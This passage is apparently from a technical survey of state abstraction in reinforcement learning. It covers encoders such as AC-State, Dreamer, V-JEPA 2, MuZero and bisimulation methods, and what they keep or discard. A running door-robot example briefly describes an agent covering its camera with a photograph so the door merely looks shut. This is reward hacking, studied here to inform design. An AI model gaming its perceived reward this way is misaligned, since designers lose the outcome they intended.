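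Misra and colleagues tested HOMER on a "combination lock" with ten actions. At each step there are two good states, each with its own correct action, which leads at random to one of the next two good states. Any other action leads to a bad state for the rest of the episode, sometimes with a small reward as bait. The full reward of 1 comes only at the end. With 100 steps, random actions earn it with probability $10^{-100}$. The agent sees the state as 128 noisy, scrambled numbers.

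HOMER solved locks of every length tested, up to 100 steps, within a limit of ten million episodes. Two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, failed beyond 3 steps. With a bonus for unfamiliar observations, they solved locks of up to 25 steps. Du and colleagues' algorithm failed at every length because it could not separate the two good states. For the 100-step lock, the first term of the bound alone is about $5 \times 10^{10}$ even with only three codes, so HOMER did far better than its guarantee. But these inputs are much simpler than photographs, and HOMER could decode them with a linear function.

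The bound applies to the amount of experience, not the computing time. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), learning in block MDPs is typically computationally intractable, so researchers study its difficulty assuming the agent can already solve certain supervised learning problems. HOMER is efficient under this assumption because its steps consist of training classifiers and policies on labelled data.

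### Predicting the first action

If a television plays in the background, HOMER has to treat the television's picture as part of the hidden state, because one frame helps to predict the next. Even ten lamps that switch on and off independently multiply the number of hidden states by 1,024 and the first term of HOMER's bound by about $10^{24}$.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, try to keep in the latent state only what the agent can control or that affects its control. They compare the problem to a video game, whose rules take up far less space than its graphics. *Link's Awakening* grew from 8 MB in 1993 to 5.8 GB in a 2019 remake with similar gameplay.

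Their method, AC-State, gives a classifier the codes of two images, $x_t$ and $x_{t+k}$, and trains it to name the first action the agent took between them. The classifier $p$ and the state map $\phi$ learn together by minimizing

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = \mathbb E\big[-\log p\big(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+k}), k\big)\big],$$

where $k$ varies at random from 1 to a limit $K$. Many maps achieve the lowest possible loss, including one that gives every image its own code. AC-State therefore looks for the map with the fewest codes among them.

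The learned states exclude the television because it contains no information about the robot's action. If the robot chooses its actions without regard to the television and cannot affect it, any given picture is equally likely whichever action the robot took. The robot's position does contain information about the action, since moving left and moving right lead to different places.

Predicting the action between neighbouring images is not enough to separate all the states. Suppose a robot moves forward or back along six squares, and a map gives them the codes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A change from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 or 3 to 1 means the robot moved forward, and the reverse changes mean it moved back. If the code stays the same, the robot has hit a wall, and the code identifies which wall. These three codes therefore predict every action, although they merge the first square with the fourth. They fail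 when the task is to predict the first action from images two steps apart. From the second square, the robot can reach the fourth in two steps only by starting forward and the first only by starting back, but both squares have code 1.

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and moving toys in view. AC-State recovered all nine positions. A one-step version merged the three positions in the middle row, and an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, merged positions that looked alike. In a simulation with nine mazes, each with its own agent, AC-State kept the position of the agent whose actions it received and discarded the positions of the other eight.

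The proof assumes that the controllable part has finitely many states, changes deterministically and lets the agent reach any state from any other, which excludes permanent damage. It also assumes that the actions in the training data do not depend on anything the map should discard. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) criticizes this last condition because it requires data that are already free of the influence AC-State is supposed to remove. If a robot moved left whenever the television showed football, the picture would help predict the robot's actions, so AC-State would keep that information.

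Random actions satisfy the condition, but they may explore poorly. In one version of the mazes, a third of the actions sent the agent back to a corner, and random actions left much of the maze unexplored. An agent that used its learned states to plan routes to rarely visited places reached every part. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that when the agent plans this way, errors in the learned map can make its actions depend on the background.

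### Counterexamples and a repair

Lamb and colleagues set the limit $K$ to the diameter $D$, the most steps the agent ever needs to get from one state to another by the shortest route. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows that this limit can be too small.

One of their examples has four states, which one can picture as stops for a delivery robot. From the depot, "left" leads to the shop and then back to the depot. "Right" leads to the yard, then the warehouse, then back. At the other three stops, both actions simply move the robot on. The diameter is 3, and the first action from the depot leads to these places:

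| Steps after leaving the depot | Possible places if the first action was "left" | Possible places if it was "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shop | yard |
| 2 | depot | warehouse |
| 3 | shop, yard | depot |
| 4 | depot, warehouse | shop, yard |

For up to three steps, the classifier never has to distinguish the shop from the warehouse, because the robot cannot reach one in the same number of steps as the other. It has to do so only at four steps. With $K = 3$, AC-State can therefore give the two places the same code, even though the robot controls which one it visits. A designer who wanted the robot at the warehouse could not express this as a utility function over the learned states.

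Levine and colleagues prove that $K = 2D^2 + D$ is enough whenever some number of steps can separate every pair of states. For $D = 3$ this gives 21. They also construct environments in which AC-State fails for any $K$ below roughly $D^2/2$, so the limit must grow with the square of the diameter.

In some environments no limit is long enough. If a robot on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, it can never reach a black square and a white square in the same number of steps from the same start. AC-State may then merge a black square with a white one. Levine and colleagues' repair, ACDF, adds a second loss, which requires the current code and action to predict the next code:

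$$\mathcal L_{\text{ACDF}}(\phi) = \mathcal L(\phi) + \mathbb E\big[-\log g\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid \phi(x_t), a_t\big)\big]$$

Here $g$ is another classifier, trained jointly with $\phi$. If two merged squares lead to squares with different codes, $g$ cannot reliably predict the next code, and the loss rises. If $K is large enough and unlimited data cover every possible transition, a map that minimizes both losses correctly represents what the agent controls.

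In the nine-maze task, AC-State and ACDF each learned a usable map in 20 of 20 training runs. When the agent's movements were periodic, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues concede that the failures are in some sense edge cases, since AC-State works with $K = D$ if there is even one state in which the agent can stay put. ACDF's extra loss still helped in their simulations, and it also reduced the amount of data needed in an environment where AC-State was already correct.

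Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved in two directions. One is learning from less informative data. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) looks for the controllable state in recordings that do not include the actions. The other is using action prediction in neural networks whose codes are lists of continuous numbers. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) uses action prediction to stop a network from giving every image the same code. Such a network would predict its next code perfectly but identify the action no better than chance. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) returns to one-step action prediction, with continuous states and actions, and acknowledges that the proofs for AC-State do not cover this case. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) compares one-step action prediction with methods that reconstruct a whole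 series of actions.

### What the agent does not control

AC-State discards the television because the agent cannot affect it, but a utility function may depend on things the agent cannot affect. Lamb and colleagues claim that their states are sufficient for optimal behaviour only if the reward does not depend on what AC-State discards.

Ignoring this condition is sometimes harmless. Let $s$ be the part of the world that the agent controls and $e$ the part that changes regardless of its actions. Suppose the utility is a sum, $U(s,e) = U_1(s) + U_2(e)$. The expected total of $U_2$ is then the same under every policy, so the agent can choose its actions by $U_1$ alone. A robot that values both a shut door and sunny weather can ignore the weather when choosing actions, although it cannot judge from its states how good its situation is overall.

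Losing $e$ matters when $e$ changes which $s$ is best, as it did when the robot on the track had to avoid the door while the lamp was on. The robot cannot affect the lamp, so AC-State would keep the robot's position and drop the lamp, and the robot could not tell when to back away from the door. More training data would not help, because a map that keeps the lamp has more codes and predicts the robot's actions no better.

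Many practical problems depend on things outside the agent's control. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the examples of customer demand in inventory management and the types of job that arrive at a cloud computing system. A shop cannot control demand, but it should order more when demand is high. Demand also changes the stock directly, so this problem violates AC-State's assumptions even without considering the reward.

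AC-State can also keep information that the task does not require. If a robot can operate ten light switches that are irrelevant to its task, its map needs 1,024 codes for every code the task requires. Hutter's criterion would tend to merge these codes because the switches do not help to predict rewards, and it would keep the lamp on the track, which does help to predict them. However, Hutter's criterion needs rewards to learn from, and a map chosen for one reward may be useless for the next. AC-State's map works for any utility function that depends only on what the agent controls.

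A designer who knows which uncontrolled facts matter can add them to the controllable state. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, study agents that keep such variables and learn how they change. In the class of problems they consider, the main terms of their regret bound depend only on the number of uncontrolled states, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. Adding the lamp to the track robot's map doubles its number of states, but adding everything on a television screen would bring back the problem AC-State was meant to solve.

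## Learning compact states with neural networks

HOMER and AC-State give each image one code from a short list. Most agents that now learn from images instead use a neural network, the encoder, to turn each image into a list of numbers called a latent state. The encoder and the agent's memory of earlier images together form the state map. Training adjusts the encoder to lower a loss, which measures how badly the system does at some task, such as redrawing the image or predicting the next reward. The choice of task largely determines which situations get the same latent state.

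Suppose the door robot's room also contains a television, which covers 400 of the camera's 4,096 pixels, and a hearing aid on the floor, which covers four. The robot can push the hearing aid, but its reward depends only on the door, which neither object affects. The designer cares where the hearing aid ends up but did not include it in the reward. A utility function defined later over the latent states can protect the hearing aid only if those states still record it.

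### Reconstructing the image

An encoder can learn alongside a decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the image from the latent state. The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer series. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learned over 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of agents that learn inside a latent model of the world.

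DreamerV3's latent state has two parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ is a list of continuous numbers that depends only on the past. The encoder combines it with the new image $x_t$ to produce $z_t$, a list of discrete variables. Each variable takes one of 16 codes in the smallest version of the network and one of 96 in the largest. DreamerV2 introduced discrete codes to replace the continuous variables of the first Dreamer (*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, 2020). The number of possible states is still very large. Even ten variables with 64 codes each have about $10^{18}$ combinations, so DreamerV3 relies on neural networks to generalize between states rather than counting visits to each one.

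The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ measures how badly the latent state predicts the current image, the reward, and whether the episode continues. The other two terms measure how much information the new image adds to what $h_t$ already predicts about $z_t$. Minimizing $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ improves that prediction, and minimizing $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ makes $z_t$ easier to predict. The network could minimize both terms by storing nothing about the image in $z_t$. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch them off whenever the added information is below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits.

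*MuDreamer* (2024) points out that reconstruction forces all the information in the image through the latent state. However, large things contribute more to the reconstruction error than small ones. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the hearing aid is darker than the floor by 0.5. A decoder that leaves out the hearing aid adds $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ to the sum of squared errors. Missing a barely visible change of 1/64 in the brightness of the whole room adds $4{,}096 \times (1/64)^2$, which is also 1. Leaving out the television, at the same contrast as the hearing aid, adds 100.

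The weights in the loss also suggest how small an object can be before encoding it no longer lowers DreamerV3's loss. Suppose a dark object of $n$ pixels is randomly present or absent at each step, with equal probability. Without information about the object, the decoder minimizes its expected error by drawing the object at half strength, which is wrong by 0.25 at each pixel. With the usual factor of one half for squared errors, the average loss is about $0.031\,n$. Encoding whether the object is there takes one bit, or 0.69 nats, and $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ adds 0.1 to the loss per nat, for a total of 0.069. Encoding the object therefore lowers the overall loss if it covers at least three pixels. A hearing aid that stays in one place adds even less, because $h_t$ can carry its position from step to step. This estimate assumes that the network has spare capacity, which may not be true in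 a cluttered room.

In an earlier version of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested how much DreamerV3 depends on reconstruction. On 14 tasks, they prevented either the reconstruction error or the errors in predicted reward and value from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. In the video game Minecraft, all ten of their agents found a diamond at some point in training, and by the end they did so in 0.4% of episodes. These agents saw the game as 64 × 64 pixel images but also received an exact count of every item they carried, so they did not have to recognize small pictures of those items on the screen.

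Dreamer 4 does have to read the screen. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, return to continuous latent states and train the encoder with

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{MSE}} + 0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{LPIPS}}$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the pixels. The second compares the features that a network trained on images extracts from the two images, which tends to match human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. During training, the encoder receives each image with a random share of up to 90% of its patches hidden.

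Dreamer 4's encoder is trained without rewards. Hafner and colleagues first train it on video from 2,541 hours of recorded play, then freeze it and train the part of the model that predicts what happens next. They then add a network that predicts rewards for 20 tasks, and the agent practises entirely inside the learned model. In the real game, the agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. The 0.7% is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 had episodes half as long, used simpler controls and learned by playing the game itself. Dreamer 4 shows that a designer can add rewards to an encoder that was trained without them.

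Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the learned model. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. Small things were less reliable, and inventory items sometimes blurred or changed into something else. The model also takes in only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so if the hearing aid had been out of view for longer, the input would contain no record of where it was.

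### Predicting the next latent state

An encoder does not have to support redrawing the television if its task is to predict its own next output. For an encoder $\phi$, the self-prediction loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{self}} = -\log P\big(\bar\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid \phi(x_t), a_t\big),$$

where $P$ is a learned predictor and the bar means that training treats the target as fixed. Without some safeguard, the encoder could collapse, giving every image the same, perfectly predictable latent state.

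A one-dimensional example shows how a fixed target helps. Suppose each observation is a number $x_t$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and successive observations have correlation $\rho$. The encoder multiplies the observation by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(p\,w\,x_t - w\,x_{t+1})^2\big] = w^2\,(p^2 - 2p\rho + 1)$$

The best predictor has $p = \rho$, which leaves an error of $w^2(1-\rho^2)$. If training can change $w$ in both the prediction and the target, it can reduce the error by shrinking $w$, so the encoder collapses to zero. If training instead treats the target $w\,x_{t+1}$ as fixed at each update, the prediction $\rho\,w\,x_t$ is already the best available, so $w$ stays where it is. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, but training no longer moves towards it.

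V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, uses this safeguard and adds another. Its loss is

$$\big\|\,P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\bar E(y)\big)\,\big\|_1$$

Here $y$ is a video, $x$ is the same video with some patches removed, and $\Delta$ marks where those patches were. The predictor $P$ predicts the latent state of the missing patches. The operation $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the target as a constant when computing gradients, and $\bar E$ is a running average of recent versions of the encoder $E$, so the target changes slowly over training.

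Assran and colleagues expect such an encoder to capture what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore what is not, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from generating every detail of the future to learning which aspects of it are predictable and relevant. The latent state for one frame contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or 360,448, while the colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains only 196,608, so any simplification lies in what the numbers represent.

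To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The training data recorded how the arm moved but not whether it succeeded at any task. The user supplies a picture of the goal, whose latent state is $z_g$. The robot searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to $z_g$, takes the first action, and plans again. The negative of the distance to $z_g$ therefore serves as a utility function over model states. In three tests in laboratories that did not appear in the training video, the arm had to reach a given point and came within 4 cm each time.

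A goal picture would protect the hearing aid only weakly. The distance adds up differences over all 256 patches of the image, and the hearing aid would fill a quarter of one patch, so slight changes elsewhere could outweigh a change there. A better method is to find the hearing aid by probing the latent state. Assran and colleagues use small networks as probes to test what the frozen encoder has captured. On a set of hand-movement videos, a probe classified the action correctly 77.3% of the time. This shows that the encoder retains a good deal about motion, but not whether it would retain a hearing aid. The encoder is more likely to do so if the hearing aid moves predictably when the robot pushes it, because its position in one frame then helps to predict later ones.

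Other agents, such as DeepMDP (2019), combine self-prediction with reward prediction. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that if both predictions are exact, the latent state meets the conditions for lossless merging by bisimulation. The smallest latent state that meets them contains the door but not the hearing aid or the television. Larger ones can meet them too, even a copy of the image, provided the predictor is good enough. Whether the latent state keeps the hearing aid therefore depends on the size of the network and the course of training as well as on the two losses.

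### Predicting only rewards and values

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 for board games and Atari video games, does not predict images or later latent states of images. It encodes the present situation, moves the latent state forward through the next $K$ actions the agent really took, and lowers the loss

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r\big(r_{t+k}, \hat r_k\big) + \ell_v\big(v_{t+k}, \hat v_k\big) + \ell_\pi\big(\pi_{t+k}, \hat\pi_k\big)\Big]$$

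The hats mark the model's predictions after $k$ steps, and $K$ is typically 5. The first part compares predicted rewards with actual rewards, the second compares predicted values with estimates from later rewards, and the third compares predicted action probabilities with the choices the agent made after searching possible plans.

Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the correct values for a chosen set of policies, even if it is wrong about everything else. For example, suppose a robot patrols three rooms in a fixed order and earns a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the first. In the false model below, the robot never moves and instead earns a small reward at every step. Both models give the same values at $\gamma = 0.9$.

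| Current room | Real reward | Reward in the false model | Value in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0.369 | 3.69 |
| second | 0 | 0.299 | 2.99 |
| third | 0 | 0.332 | 3.32 |

If a model gives the correct value of every deterministic policy, its best policy is also best in the real environment, since any better policy would have a higher value in the model too. An agent that cares only about reward therefore loses nothing by planning with the model. MuZero's training would penalize the false model of the patrol, because it also requires the model to predict each reward. But it would not penalize a model in which the hearing aid always lies in the same place, since that model predicts every reward and value correctly, whatever the robot does to the real hearing aid.

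Hafner and colleagues list scores for DreamerV3, MuZero and PPO on Atari games after 200 million frames. MuZero and PPO both learn without reconstructing images.

| Game | MuZero | DreamerV3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 799 | 384 | 299 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 51,310 | 24,079 | 7,041 |
| Battle Zone | 167,412 | 419,653 | 27,816 |
| Freeway | 0 | 34 | 33 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 26,432 | 73 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 1,852 | 2,368 |

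In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, where points are frequent, MuZero scored about twice as high as DreamerV3. In the last three games, where points are rare, it scored almost nothing. As with bisimulation, predicting rewards and values does not train the encoder to distinguish between images until the agent receives a reward. This cannot fully explain the results, because PPO learned Freeway and did better than DreamerV3 in Montezuma's Revenge. The agents also explore differently, and one that happens to reach an early reward can begin to learn from it.

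### Bisimulation distances

Merging by reward does not have to be a side effect of predicting it. One can instead train the encoder so that the distance between two latent states matches the bisimulation distance between the situations they stand for. Amy Zhang and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2020, deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It takes pairs of images $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the agent's experience and lowers, in outline,

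$$\Big(\|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\| - |r_1 - r_2| - \gamma\, W\big(\hat P_1, \hat P_2\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards that followed, $\hat P_1$ and $\hat P_2$ are the predicted distributions of the next latent state, and $W$ is the distance between those distributions. The exact distance is slow to compute, so DBC assumes that both distributions are Gaussian, which gives the distance a simple formula. DBC also uses DeepMDP's self-prediction and reward-prediction losses.

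If two images of the room differ only in what is on television or where the hearing aid lies, their true bisimulation distance is zero, so a perfectly trained encoder would give them the same latent state. It would discard the hearing aid's location by design, because the method removes whatever is irrelevant to the reward, even if it matters to the designer.

Luo and colleagues explain why practical versions may not reach this ideal even for the television. The original distance is defined over every action, but the methods they study compare only what happens under the agent's own policy. Suppose one action earns 0.9 immediately and another earns 1 a step later, which makes them equally good at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that takes the first when the television shows football and the second otherwise is acting optimally. But images with and without football then lead to different immediate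 rewards, so the distance between them is no longer zero. The methods also rely on rewards collected under older policies and on an imperfect learned model.

### Tests with moving backgrounds

To test whether an encoder discards irrelevant detail, researchers often replace the plain background behind a simulated robot with photographs or video. The task and its rewards stay the same.

Reconstruction does badly in such tests when the background is complex, because the latent state has to describe the background too. The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that DreamerPro outperformed Dreamer more than fivefold when the background showed real-world scenes. DreamerPro assigns each image to one of a small set of prototypes instead of reconstructing it, as Dreamer does. The result shows that reconstruction can hurt performance, but not that an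 agent needs bisimulation distances to avoid the problem.

Luo and colleagues examined this question by comparing five methods that learn such distances with two that do not, DeepMDP and SAC. SAC is a standard algorithm whose encoder learns only from the rewards. They tested 370 combinations of task and distraction. In 14 tasks with images, the background was plain, a grey or colour photograph or video, or random noise at every pixel. A distance-learning method called RAP did best on most of these tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP were competitive, and DBC was consistently the worst of the seven. Grey video, which earlier studies had used most, was hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP, so success against it is weak evidence that learned distances help. Random noise was the hardest background, which surprised Luo and colleagues.

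They also trained agents on 20 tasks whose input was a list of numbers, such as joint angles, with random noise added. On six of these tasks, they tested the effect of layer normalization, a routine step that rescales the numbers in the latent state to a standard average and spread. The table gives the mean of the six scores, each out of 1,000.

| Method | Learns a distance? | Self-prediction loss? | Score without layer normalization | Score with it |
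|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

Without added layer normalization, SimSR was far ahead of DeepMDP, but its lead seems to come from its built-in normalization step rather than its learned distance. Once DeepMDP had a normalization step too, it did just as well without learning a distance. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, its performance dropped sharply.

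A score shows how well an agent does its task, not what its encoder discards. Luo and colleagues therefore define a denoising factor:

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}} + D_{\text{same}}}$$

$D_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance between the latent states of two inputs that agree on everything relevant to the task but have different noise. $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average for two inputs picked at random. If these distances are 1 and 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that removes all the noise has a factor of 1.

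To isolate the effect of the distance loss, they trained a separate encoder with that loss alone, on data from an ordinary SAC agent. This encoder removed some noise, but less than one trained only on self-prediction. Adding the distance loss to self-prediction generally did not improve results further. On this evidence, much of the benefit that earlier work credited to bisimulation distances came from self-prediction and normalization. The study covers only simulated robots, mostly on locomotion tasks and all trained with variants of SAC, so learned distances may still help in other settings.

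A further test used backgrounds the agents had not seen in training. All seven methods struggled when the background was a fixed photograph, because it had never changed during training and the agents had little chance to learn that it did not matter. Training on video gave them more variety, though new colour videos lowered scores more than new grey ones.

These tests treat everything that does not affect the reward as noise, including the hearing aid in the door robot's room. An encoder with a perfect denoising factor therefore could not support a utility function that depends on the hearing aid.

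### Which encoders keep the hearing aid

The table compares the training signals for the same room, assuming the robot has never received a reward or penalty connected with the hearing aid.

| Training signal | Example | Television | Hearing aid | Can a later utility function depend on the hearing aid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| redrawing the image | DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 | kept | probably kept, unless it is too small or the scene too cluttered | probably |
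| predicting latent states | V-JEPA 2 | predictable parts may be kept | may be kept if it helps prediction | only if a probe can find it |
| predicting latent states and rewards | DeepMDP | may be dropped | may be dropped | not reliably |
| predicting rewards and values | MuZero | no reason to keep it | no reason to keep it | only by luck |
| matching bisimulation distances | DBC | dropped if training succeeds | dropped if training succeeds | only if training falls short |

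Because encoders are imperfect, a network trained only on rewards usually retains some information it does not need. A probe may be able to recover this information, but that depends partly on luck. Further training can remove the information without affecting the agent's reward, so a designer would have no warning that it had gone.

A designer can check an encoder by labelling some images with the position of the hearing aid and training a probe on their latent states. The probe's accuracy on new images shows how finely a utility function could distinguish positions. If two positions always produce the same latent state, no probe can separate them, and the designer has to retrain the encoder on the original images.

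If the designer knows in advance that the hearing aid matters, there is a cheaper solution. Even an encoder like MuZero's will keep the hearing aid if the loss includes a further term for predicting its position $g_t$ from the latent state:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}} = \mathcal L - \lambda \log p\big(g_t \mid \phi(x_t)\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this prediction counts, so the four pixels can matter even though the television is much larger. The encoder can then discard the television and keep the hearing aid. AC-State would also keep the hearing aid, without labels, because the robot can move it. Reconstruction is the safest of these signals for objects that nobody thought to label and the robot cannot affect, but the latent state must then also describe the television.

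## How merging states changes an agent's behaviour

A utility function over perceived states assigns one number to everything in a cell. A designer's utility function $U$ over physical states or histories therefore has an exact counterpart $u$ over perceived states,

$$U(x) = u(\phi(x)) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

only if $U$ is constant on each cell. Hutter calls such functions φ-uniform. If an encoder drops the hearing aid from its latent states, any utility function that depends on the hearing aid breaks this condition.

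When $U$ varies within a cell $c$, the designer still has to choose one number for it. The natural choice is an average,

$$u(c) = \sum_{x \in c} w(x)\,U(x),$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of the agent's visits to the cell that are visits to $x$. These shares depend on what the agent does, so a number that is right for one policy can be wrong for another.

### The door robot with two cells and with three

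If states are merged into two cells, "looks open" and "looks shut", the utility function "1 if the door is shut" is not constant on "looks shut", because that cell includes states where the door is open. Every utility function over these cells that assigns a higher value to "looks shut" makes the door robot hang the photograph, just as a utility function over images did.

A third cell, "camera covered", with a utility of 0.5 makes the robot push instead.

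The designer's utility function still varies within the new cell, and 0.5 is correct only for a robot that leaves the door alone once the photograph is up. If the designer instead saw a robot keep pushing the door behind the photograph, and raised the 0.5 to 0.8, hanging the photograph would be worth as much as pushing. The robot would then have no reason to push once the photograph was up, and if it stopped, the door would be shut only half the time.

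Even with the value at 0.5, this robot does not behave exactly like one that values the door itself. Suppose someone else hangs the photograph, and the robot can spend a step taking it down. A robot that values the door ignores the photograph and keeps pushing. The three-cell robot gets 0.5 for every step with a covered camera, so it takes the photograph down first. It therefore makes one fewer push, which lowers the expected number of steps with a shut door by 0.3.

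### A better action that loses after merging

Merging can also reverse an agent's preference between two actions. Hutter gives an example with two raw states and two actions, α and β.

| Raw state | Reward for α | Reward for β | Next state after α | Next state after β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 | always 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | always 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The discount factor is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. Action α gives a higher reward in both states, so an agent that can tell them apart always chooses it.

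Now suppose the two states are merged into one cell. An agent that always takes α is in state 0 from the second step onwards, so α earns 1/6 per step. An agent that always takes β spends half its time in each state, so β earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$ per step. A merged model built from these averages gives β the higher reward, so an agent using that model chooses β.

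The reversal happens because each action changes how often each raw state occurs. The average for α covers only visits to the poor state, while half the visits averaged for β are to the good one. If both actions were averaged over the same mix of states, with a share $p$ of visits in state 1, α would earn more, with an average of $(1-p)/6 + p$ compared with $p/2$ for β.

The merge does harm even though one action is optimal throughout the cell. The optimal values of the two states are 1/6 and 1, and Hutter uses the example to show that his theorem on merging by optimal value fails if those values may differ freely within a cell. The example works for discount factors below 2/5. Above that, β really is the better action in state 0, because it may lead to state 1. Hutter notes that other examples cover every discount factor below 1.

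Always taking β earns more per step in the long run than always taking α, so in one respect the merged agent's choice is reasonable. The agent has in effect replaced the designer's discounted utility with a long-run average. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) prove that if each observation's discounted value under a policy is weighted by how often the policy leads there, the total is the policy's average reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. Ranking policies by this total therefore gives the same order for every discount factor. A designer who set $\gamma = 0$ because only the next step matters would not want to rank policies this way.

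### How the agent's data shape the merged model

The values 1/6 and 1/4 come from an agent that tries each action for a long stretch. If it instead tosses a coin at every step to choose between α and β, it is in state 1 a quarter of the time, whichever action it is about to take.

| How the agent gathers data | Average reward for α | Average reward for β | Action that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
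| a long run of α, then a long run of β | 0.167 | 0.25 | β |
| a coin toss at every step | 0.375 | 0.125 | α |

Both rows use the same environment and state map. If the agent recorded the raw states separately, it would learn the same model whichever way it gathered data.

A designer who uses records from one policy to predict the reward of another can therefore be misled. From the coin-toss data, the designer would predict that always taking α earns 0.375 per step, but it earns 0.167. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, warn that such predictions are inherently prone to bias when part of the state is hidden, and that the errors can be arbitrarily large.

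Q-learning has the same weakness. Singh and colleagues prove that when several states produce the same observation and the agent explores with a fixed random policy, its estimates converge to values that depend on that policy. In Hutter's example, the estimates of an agent that explores by coin toss would converge to 0.375 and 0.125.

An agent's policy also changes as it learns, which changes the mix of raw states behind its counts. The algorithm R-MAX explores by treating any action it has rarely tried as if it earned the highest possible reward, and it has a proven limit on how much experience it needs. Abel, in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, describes how merging states can destroy this guarantee. This can happen because the rewards and transition probabilities of a cell are well defined only for a fixed policy, and agents rarely follow one while they learn.

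A further problem is that the agent's samples may not be independent (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022, *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose there is an even chance that someone has permanently covered the door robot's camera with the photograph. The door starts shut, and the robot, which has only the two cells "looks open" and "looks shut", pushes at every step. The first push leads to "looks shut" with probability 0.9, the average of 1 and 0.8. If the image instead shows an open door, the camera cannot be covered, so the next push from "looks shut" leads to "looks shut" with probability 0.8. After a thousand pushes, the recorded frequency of staying in "looks shut" will be close to 1 or 0.8, not 0.9. The usual proofs about learning by counting do not apply because they assume independent samples.

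Starre and colleagues recover a guarantee for R-MAX by using inequalities for martingales, which allow the probabilities of each sample to depend on earlier ones. They compare the agent's counts with an average weighted by how often the agent was in each raw state. With enough samples, the two are very likely to be close. If every state in a cell has nearly the same rewards and transition probabilities, all such averages are similar, so it hardly matters which one the agent learns. This condition excludes a cell that contains both real doors and photographs of doors.

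### Aliasing, randomness and memory

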